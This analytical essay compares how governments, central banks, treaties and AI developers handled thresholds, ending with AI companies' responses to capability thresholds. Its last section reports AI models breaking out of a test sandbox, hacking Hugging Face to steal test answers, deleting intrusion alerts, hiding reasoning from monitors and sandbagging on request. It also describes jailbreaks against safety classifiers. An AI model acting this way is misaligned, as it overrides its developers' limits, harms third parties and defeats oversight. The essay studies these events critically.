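On August 20, 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama what might lead the United States to use force in Syria's civil war. Obama said the movement or use of "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" would cross a red line and "change my calculus". He did not say how much use would count or how the United States would respond.

The White House took most of a year to declare that the threshold had been crossed. In April 2013 it told senators that intelligence agencies believed, with varying confidence, that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House wanted stronger proof, partly because mistaken intelligence about such weapons had helped to start the Iraq war. In June it announced that it was confident sarin had been used and that an estimated 100 to 150 people had died. It also said it would increase its support for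 the Syrian opposition, including military support, but the attacks continued.

On August 21, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the dead at 1,429, while other estimates were lower. The administration had little room left to delay, and within ten days it had publicly blamed the Syrian government. Acting on that finding would have meant entering another war in the Middle East with few allies. Britain's House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. On August 31 Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress, where he soon seemed likely to lose.

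On September 9 Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up its chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea within hours. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan five days later, and Congress never held a full vote on the strike. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

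Defenders of Obama count this as a success for the red line. Syria had not admitted to having chemical weapons before the threat of an attack, and bombing could hardly have removed 1,300 tonnes of them safely. Critics reply that Obama had promised consequences and then looked for a reason not to impose them, and that the Syrian government learned it could go on killing people by other means. The government also kept or rebuilt some of what it had promised to give up. International investigators held it responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. President Donald Trump responded with 59 cruise missiles, and the United States, Britain and France struck again after a suspected chemical attack a year later.

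Both readings fit the facts because Obama had never said how he would respond. Tonnes of the weapons were removed, but the punitive strike some people expected did not happen. Critics also argue that backing down encouraged Russia to seize Crimea in 2014, but this is much harder to show. In *Calculating Credibility*, a 2005 study of several Cold War crises and the approach to the Second World War, Daryl Press found that leaders judged an opponent's threats mostly by its power and interests at the time and paid little attention to whether it had kept earlier promises.

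### Soldiers as tripwires

Some military commitments try to remove the choice about whether to respond. A government stations a small force where an enemy would have to attack it, on the theory that the soldiers' deaths would make the attack undeniable and staying out of the war politically impossible. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described the Western garrison in Berlin this way. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote of what its 7,000 American troops could do against the Soviet army.

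Dan Reiter and Paul Poast disputed this theory in 2021, in *The Truth About Tripwires*. A small force cannot stop an invasion, so an attacker may expect to seize its target before help arrives. Retaking it would be much harder for the defender's government than holding it. The deaths of a few soldiers may not commit that government to war either. Reiter and Poast conclude that a deployment large enough to affect the fighting deters an attack much better than a token one.

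Korea in 1950 fits their argument. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops the year before and left about 500 military advisers, who did not deter the North from invading or prevent it from taking Seoul in three days. President Truman sent an army, but mainly because he feared what the Soviet Union would do if the invasion succeeded. In Lebanon, deaths had the opposite effect to what the theory predicts. A bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut in October 1983, and President Reagan had withdrawn the marines by the end of February 1984.

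In *The Tripwire Effect*, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested whether soldiers' deaths greatly increase public support for going to war, as they should if tripwires work as Schelling thought. In survey experiments, they asked Americans about imagined attacks abroad and varied whether American soldiers were among the victims. The soldiers' deaths had a small effect at best. A survey cannot reproduce the anger that follows a real attack, and presidents don't always wait for public opinion. Still, the result suggests that a government can remain free to decide what to do even after a tripwire has undeniably been crossed.

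### Famous failures and ordinary cases

Egypt, Syria and the Franco-German deficits are well known because something went wrong. A trigger that works quietly gets little attention, and a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out. Suppose that 80 of 100 triggers work and 20 fail, and that one in 20 successes becomes well known, compared with three in four failures. The well-known cases would then be four successes and 15 failures, so nearly four fifths of them would be failures even though only a fifth of all triggers failed.

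The coup clause has been applied more often than the Egyptian case suggests. In September 2025 it was in force against Niger, Burkina Faso, Guinea, Burma, Mali and Sudan, and the United States had earlier applied it to Thailand for about five years. The Congressional Research Service also gives seven examples of the State Department not invoking it, from Honduras in 2009 to Chad in 2021. These examples are not a complete count, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The cases suggest that the United States applies the clause more readily to governments whose cooperation it can do without, although it has also applied it to some security partners.

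The deficit limit may also have changed behaviour without any fines. In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund study, Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender compared the deficits EU governments ran with an estimate of what they would have run without the limit. The actual deficits clustered around 3 percent, with fewer very large deficits but also fewer surpluses. Governments seem to have treated the number as a target, which restrained those with the largest deficits and gave the most careful ones less reason to save.

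Researchers have counted how often countries keep their promises to fight for an ally. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that allies had honoured only 27 percent of their alliances when war came. Twenty years later, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked what each treaty required. Many treaties applied only to certain enemies or regions, so an ally that stayed out had often broken no promise. Measured against the treaties' terms, countries had kept their word about 75 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

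Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 and found that allies honored about 50 percent of their commitments overall, with 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. The fall may partly reflect which alliances get tested. Attackers tend to avoid countries whose allies seem certain to fight, so the strongest alliances seldom appear in the data.

High compliance can also be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature within negotiators' control that seemed likely to help.

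The use of escape clauses is especially easy to misread. Several human rights treaties let a government suspend some rights in an emergency if it formally notifies the other parties. In *Emergency and Escape*, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied suspensions made between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies, and countries whose voters and courts could hold leaders to account, were the most likely to file notices. Many other governments restricted the same rights without filing one. A tally of declared exceptions would therefore make some of the more law-abiding governments look like the worst offenders.

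## Thresholds replaced when they were reached

A government that openly changes a threshold is easier to criticise than one that quietly ignores it, because the change leaves a record. The change may be justified if people have learned that the threshold measures the wrong thing, but those who only want to avoid the response it was meant to trigger will tend to give the same reason.

### Unemployment at 7 percent

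In August 2013 the Bank of England wanted to assure businesses that it would not raise interest rates at the first sign of recovery, so its Monetary Policy Committee said it intended to keep its main rate at 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Any of three "knockouts" would end this guidance early. One, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), was a forecast that inflation in 18 to 24 months would more likely than not be at least half a point above the 2 percent target. The others concerned the public's expectations of inflation and risks to the financial system.

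Mark Carney, the Bank of England's governor, wrote to the chancellor that its interest rate would not automatically rise if unemployment fell to 7 percent, and that 7 percent was not a target. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent. According to City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, reaching 7 percent would require about 750,000 more jobs. The Bank expected this to take about three years.

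Unemployment had fallen to 7.1 percent by February 12, 2014, when the Bank announced new guidance. It would now judge spare capacity, which is how much more the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. Markit's *Bank of England sets out expected course for interest rates* (2014) counted some 18 measures in place of the single unemployment rate.

The Bank used unemployment as a stand-in for spare capacity, and its forecast assumed that workers would become more productive as the economy recovered. Instead, companies met rising demand mostly by hiring, so unemployment fell quickly. The Bank still put spare capacity at 1 to 1.5 percent of national income, according to Pearson's *The MPC* (2014), and only about half of that came from unemployment being higher than it needed to be. Inflation was back at its target. Before unemployment reached 7 percent, the Bank therefore had evidence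 that that number was a poor guide to when rates should rise.

Similarly, the US Federal Reserve said in December 2012 that rates near zero would be appropriate at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent and inflation remained under control. It dropped the 6.5 percent threshold in March 2014. ThinkAdvisor's *Fed changes interest rate policy linking to wider data range* (2014) reported that unemployment had fallen faster than the Fed's policymakers predicted. The Fed's chair, Janet Yellen, had told lawmakers that the unemployment rate alone was not an adequate gauge of the economy.

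| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold announced | August 2013 | December 2012 |
| Unemployment threshold | 7% | 6.5% |
| When it expected to get there | 2016 | 2015 |
| Threshold replaced | February 2014, with unemployment at 7.1% | March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7% |
| Unemployment fell below it | Three months to February 2014 | April 2014 |
| First rise above the promised rate | August 2018, with unemployment at about 4% | December 2015, with unemployment at 5% |

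The Federal Reserve (2014) maintained that the new guidance did not change its intentions. It had a good case, since it had said in December 2013 that rates would probably stay low well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. Fortune's *The Fed doesn't care about the unemployment rate anymore* (2014) noted that the Fed had always treated the number as a guidepost rather than a trigger. Professional forecasters seem to have understood the British threshold the same way. According to the Bank of England's *Minutes January 2014* (2014), those surveyed by Reuters now expected unemployment to reach 7 percent sooner, in February 2015, but had not changed when they expected the first rate rise.

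Buckley, in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, complained that the Bank of England had given up a conditional commitment and gone back to ordinary discretion. This was a real loss, because people outside the committee could check whether unemployment had reached 7 percent but couldn't tell when 18 indicators together justified action.

The evidence the banks had in early 2014 about productivity, inflation and spare capacity is a better defence of them than how long they later kept rates low without inflation taking off. Nobody knew then that this would happen, so relying on it would be outcome bias.

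Neither bank broke its promise, which was only to keep interest rates low until unemployment reached a certain level. Crossing an AI threshold, by contrast, is usually supposed to start an obligation. If an AI company replaced a threshold with 18 indicators just before a model crossed it, the company could avoid that obligation.

### A naval treaty that planned for its own revision

The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the negotiations in January and Italy did not sign, so the treaty had to allow for rivals who might build bigger ships. It therefore included what diplomats called escalator clauses, which set out how the limits could rise. The text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

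The 14-inch gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five powers that had signed the 1922 Washington treaty failed to accept it by April 1, 1937. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that Japan had refused on March 27 (Hansard, 1937), and the higher limit applied without needing a vote.

The higher limit allowed bigger guns but did not require them. In June the United States again asked the other naval powers whether they would keep to 14 inches, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Japan would not, and the Americans put 16-inch guns on the two battleships they had begun. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new ships. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Gun Limitation* (1937) reported that Britain thought them good enough whatever Japan did.

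Raising the tonnage limit took longer. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship over the limits, any member could depart from those limits as far as its security required. That member first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and consult them on keeping the departures small. After three months, every member was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

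By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building larger battleships. On February 5, Britain, France and the United States told Japan that without assurances to the contrary, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic", according to a chronology on ibiblio. Japan refused to disclose its plans. Japanese naval circles argued that a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to *Navy Strength* on Papers Past.

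In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1938) admitted on March 8 that the three governments had "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and that relying on Article 25 was "open to serious objection". He preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances. But that article let members depart from their yearly building programmes and did not mention the size limits. A few days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull agreed to use Article 25 and suggested saying that Japan's silence left "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

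The reports were right, as Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, in November 1937. But the governments acted on suspicion, and they expressed more confidence in public than Hull did in private. They also used their suspicion to loosen a limit, whereas the AI companies that acted on doubt in 2025 added safeguards. A rule that lets a party loosen a limit on suspicion is easier to abuse, because a party that wants to escape the limit has a reason to believe the worst of its rivals.

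The consultation did change the American position. The United States at first wanted no new limit, which the British feared would encourage other European navies to build larger ships, as a State Department telegram recorded in April. The Americans accepted a limit largely because of the British arguments, but would go no lower than 45,000 tons, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*.

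On June 30, 1938, three months after the formal notices, the three governments signed a protocol setting that limit and keeping the maximum gun size at 16 inches. Hansard (1938) records the announcement in Parliament. Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being. Britain signed similar terms with Germany the same day, and Italy joined the protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

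The members honoured the treaty when they renegotiated the limit, because revising it was the response they had agreed on. They gave notice, stated their reasons, waited and replaced the old limit with one 29 percent higher. This did not stop the arms race. Japan had not accepted either limit, and war broke out in Europe 14 months later. A procedure for revising a threshold can keep the parties honest with one another without making anyone much safer.

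### Sixteen Medicare warnings

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people. It gets part of its money from dedicated sources, such as payroll taxes and premiums, and most of the rest from the general budget. A 2003 law tells the programme's trustees to check every year whether the part that dedicated sources do not cover will exceed 45 percent of spending in the current year or any of the next six. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) illustrates the test with estimates for 2012, when Medicare was expected to spend $585.0 billion and collect $289.3 billion from dedicated sources:

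(585.0 − 289.3) / 585.0 = 50.5 percent

If the trustees find an excess in two reports in a row, they issue a funding warning. The president must then send Congress a bill in response within 15 days of submitting the next budget, and Congress must consider it under faster rules. But Congress does not have to pass anything, and no automatic cuts follow if it doesn't.

The trustees issued the first warning in 2007. President George W. Bush believed the Constitution did not allow Congress to demand a bill from the president, but he sent one in February 2008. In July the House of Representatives voted to switch off its fast procedure for the rest of that Congress, and in January 2009 it did the same for the next two years. Each vote needed only a simple majority. The Senate left its own procedure in place but did not act on the bill either.

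In their 2009 report, the trustees predicted that the share would first exceed 45 percent in fiscal year 2014, but it did so in 2010, while the House procedure was still suspended. The House has not waived its procedure since that Congress ended, but this has made no difference because no later president has sent a bill. The Obama administration said it considered the requirement advisory. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the Constitution supports that view, since the president remains free to decide what the bill contains.

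There were no warnings from 2014 to 2017, partly because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and other laws had improved the forecast for Medicare's finances. Congress did not pass those laws in response to the warnings. The warnings resumed in 2018, and the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) contains the ninth in a row. The 16 warnings since 2007 have prompted one presidential proposal and no law. McDermott+'s *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare's financial status* confirms that neither the administration nor Congress has acted on the warnings since 2018.

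Critics had good reasons to dislike the 45 percent test. In the 2012 example, Congress could have got back to 45 percent by raising another $32.5 billion in payroll taxes, cutting $59.0 billion from hospital insurance, or cutting $108.2 billion from the part that covers doctors' services. But the first two would not have reduced Medicare's draw on the general budget, because payroll taxes pay for most of the hospital insurance. The measure could also worsen without any increase in Medicare spending. In *Element of Medicare Trustees' Report Could Spell Trouble for Beneficiaries* (2005), the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculated that repealing a tax whose revenue goes to Medicare would move the crossing from 2012 to 2007.

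These were arguments for a better test. Congress could have adopted one at any time, but it has kept the old test for more than 20 years without acting on it.

### How to judge a revision

One obvious check is whether the threshold was changed before or after it was crossed. The House changed its procedure after the warning had arrived and the president had sent the bill that the procedure was meant for. EU governments loosened their deficit rules in 2005 after some of them had broken the old ones. But a change made before the crossing can also be an evasion if everyone can see the crossing coming, as they could when British unemployment was a tenth of a percentage point above the threshold. The naval gun clause gives stronger assurance because the parties wrote it a year before they had Japan's answer.

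New evidence should also support the change, as it did at the Bank of England. The main objections to the Medicare test, by contrast, were as good in 2003 as in 2008. The Bank was also prepared for its threshold to be wrong in the other direction, since its knockouts would have let it raise rates before unemployment reached 7 percent. Outsiders may find it hard to judge evidence that only the party making the change holds. Hull's doubts, for example, were in a diplomatic telegram that the public could not read.

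It matters who approved the change and whether they would benefit from it. A House majority suspended the House's own duty. The Bank's committee also rewrote its own guidance, but it was still bound by an inflation target that the government had set and the committee could not change. Members of the naval treaty could not veto one another's departures, but they had to explain their own to governments with an interest in keeping those departures small.

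Finally, a change to a threshold should replace any protection it removes. The naval powers replaced a 35,000-ton limit with a 45,000-ton one, and the Bank replaced a clear number with a vaguer set of indicators. The House dropped its procedure without replacing it, which is the best evidence that it was avoiding the issue rather than correcting a bad measure.

None of these checks would detect a threshold that everyone ignores. The Medicare law still requires a bill after every warning, so someone checking only for revisions would find nothing wrong with it since 2009.

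## What AI companies did when models reached misuse thresholds

AI models began to reach published danger thresholds in 2025, first for help with biological weapons and later for cyberattacks. Companies mostly kept promises that only required them to add safeguards before releasing a model. Their record is worse where a threshold would have restricted their own research or kept a model off the market.

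| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Could not rule out a crossing | Added safeguards and released it |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | "High" in biology | Could not rule out a crossing | Added safeguards and released it |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | Lying more than half the time on a test | Limit did not apply to a coding model | Released it |
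| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | "High" in cybersecurity | Could not rule out a crossing | Added safeguards against misuse and released it; critics say others were missing |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Threshold crossed | Paused some training, delayed the release, then released it with stronger safeguards |

### What the tests can show

In three of these five cases the developer did not know whether its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available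 by the time such studies finished.

OpenAI's biology scores are similarly hard to interpret. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's recent models all beat the typical expert on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but all did worse than the typical scientist with a PhD on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory methods. Neither result shows whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

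A slow trial can still be useful, but mainly if it finds that a model is dangerous. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the developer releases a new model every three months. When the results arrive, the tested model is three generations old. If it helped novices, the newer models can presumably help them at least as much, unless their safeguards are better. If it did not, that result applies only to the old model. A developer that waits for proof of danger before acting may therefore release several dangerous models first. If it waits for proof of safety instead, it may never have that proof for its latest model.

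Quick tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing those abilities out. It had also promised a buffer below its thresholds, but with its methods it could not predict abilities confidently enough to establish one.

When the evidence is this uncertain, a company's response depends largely on how its policy treats doubtful cases. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it.

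### Anthropic acts without being sure

Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4 and announced new protections for the model on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stood in for parts of this work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed stronger protections but could not rule out that it did.

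After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had decided to protect the next, most advanced one in this way even if tests had not yet shown that it was necessary. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them.

The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), have two parts. The first is meant to prevent users from getting help with weapons. Separate language models called classifiers read what users ask and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. Building a weapon would take help with many steps over a long period, so the classifiers are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's restrictions. They are not meant to stop someone from learning a single fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

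Anthropic also monitors conversations afterwards, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen the classifiers against new ones within days or weeks. It can exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The second part protects the weights with more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and allowing only approved software on staff computers. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so larger models take longer to steal. Copying two terabytes of weights at one megabyte per second (both figures are invented) would take about 23 days, and the thief might be caught in that time. Anthropic designed these defences against sophisticated criminals and other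 non-state attackers.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 must stop. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people with inside access who work for, or under pressure from, a foreign state. The May 14 amendment excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave no reason for it in its public summary.

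Anthropic's change was a renegotiation, because it reduced the promised protection just before a model was due to receive it. It may have weakened the promise more than the actual security, since rules such as two-person authorisation make insider theft harder anyway. Anthropic published the change before the launch, but outsiders could not check whether it had a better reason than the approaching deadline.

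Anthropic otherwise did what it had promised and kept the safeguards running. In February 2026 it reported that it had continued to improve them and that their cost to the company had been reasonable.

### OpenAI follows, and Google sounds alarms

OpenAI uses two thresholds in each area of danger, "High" and "Critical". In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching "High" in biology. The next month it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It added a monitor in which a fast classifier flags conversations on dangerous subjects and a slower model then judges whether a response is safe to show. OpenAI has since treated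 its GPT-5 series models as "High" in biology too.

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning alert below each of its thresholds. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the cyberattack alert without reaching the threshold. The company said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model on the market. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November, Gemini 3 Pro also set off the cyberattack alert, and Google found that it too was below the threshold.

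An alert makes it easier for a company to admit a worrying result, because the company can still release the model. But when successive models set off the same alert, outsiders have only the company's word that none of them has reached the threshold.

Google has also faced a dispute about when it has to test. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that the updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had carried out further safety checks. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had its own safety documentation.

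Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The evidence is circumstantial, and Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against such lapses. But the score had more than doubled, which seems enough to require new evaluations whichever model Deep Think used.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a threshold that needed almost no interpretation. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. This was a limit on honesty rather than on ability, intended to reduce the risk of losing control of a model.

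A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. People rely less on a coding tool for general information, so its dishonest answers may mislead fewer of them. But Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that carries out tasks on a computer than with one that only chats.

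xAI did not hold the model back or revise the limit first, so it ignored its own threshold. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also describes it as just below the limit, so it is presumably the share of lies.) That model complied, though lying 49 percent of the time is hardly safer than lying 51 percent of the time.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

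OpenAI expected its models to reach its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below "High", but in December Axios reported that the company was preparing as though each new model could reach that level.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as "High", the level for models that remove an obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks. Such a model might carry out a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit useful security flaws without human help.

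OpenAI used three tests, and this was its first model to pass all of them. In the most realistic test, which involved attacking simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. During one early run, it found a key that the designers had left exposed by mistake and used it to delete the alerts its attack had triggered. But it failed some of the hardest scenarios and solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a model to cross the threshold, so it again acted without being sure that the model had crossed it.

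OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some heavy users of its hacking abilities to verify their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the main monitor and found six universal jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. The UK government's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78 percent of requests with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI went ahead despite these known gaps because it expected further jailbreaks to be hard to find and thought it could still detect and ban the people who used them. Its Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards good enough.

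Five days after the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out another safeguard its framework calls for, protection against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and one with strong hacking skills could use them against the company itself, for example by sabotaging research. The group said OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding. Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, covers the complaint and OpenAI's reply.

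OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the protection only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The system card gives good reasons to doubt this reply. In it, OpenAI had admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It also reports that US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use checked activity only after the fact and would not have met the stricter reading.

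OpenAI may always have intended the narrower rule, but it published that interpretation on the day it released the first model to which the broader one would have applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. Reinterpreting a threshold can have the same effect as renegotiating it, without a change to the text or a vote. American presidents had similarly continued aid to Pakistan by reading the word "possess" narrowly.

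### The first "Critical" model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" of a model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought these models had already reached that level. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had.

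A model is "Critical" if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a plain reading of this definition covered the Hugging Face attack, but conceded that the phrase about severity left room for argument. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High".

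That statement came on August 7 in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced that another model, Astra, might have reached "Critical". OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing.

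On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and now considered them sufficient. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

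The new safeguards improved on the old ones. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

But Astra may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. The *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation without being caught, it could do so. Nobody found it doing this unprompted, but the ability makes it harder to trust a low score the next time a model approaches a threshold.

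OpenAI had promised to halt development, but it stopped only some of the work on Astra. In February it had treated a model as "High" because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but in August the same degree of doubt did not lead it to declare Astra "Critical". By the time it made that declaration, it had also decided that the safeguards were ready, so the declaration came too late to require a halt. OpenAI did act on its doubts, and several weeks of work went into the safeguards, so it is fair to say it partly honoured the threshold.

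It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework that Californian law requires. In May 2026 it published a second framework to meet this requirement, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier for GPT-5.6 or Astra by mid-September. OpenAI said that its older framework remained the basis of its safety work and that it was confident it complied with the law. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had made most obvious.

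In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state wins, companies may have more to fear from lawsuits over broken published promises than from fines under SB 53, which are at most $1 million per violation.

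### Has a threshold stopped a release?

None of the five thresholds in the table permanently kept a model off the market. They may still have worked, because a threshold can lead a company to prepare. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready when it launched Opus 4, so it didn't need to delay the release, and it says its policy led it to build stronger safeguards.

The promise to wait for safeguards matters only when a model is finished before they are. OpenAI waited with Astra, but it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which was also such a case if the critics read OpenAI's framework correctly. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 was an even simpler case, since no extra safeguard could make the model's score acceptable under xAI's rule.

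Astra is therefore the best evidence that a threshold can delay a release, but the Hugging Face attack makes it hard to tell how much the threshold mattered. OpenAI has written that it paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and cited Astra's rating as well, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, and a company under that much scrutiny might have slowed down without any written commitment.

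In a second possible case, OpenAI pulled a new model at the end of September after widespread security worries, probably delaying GPT-6.1, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. This would count only if OpenAI's framework had required the withdrawal, because a company can also pull a model over security concerns that involve no threshold.

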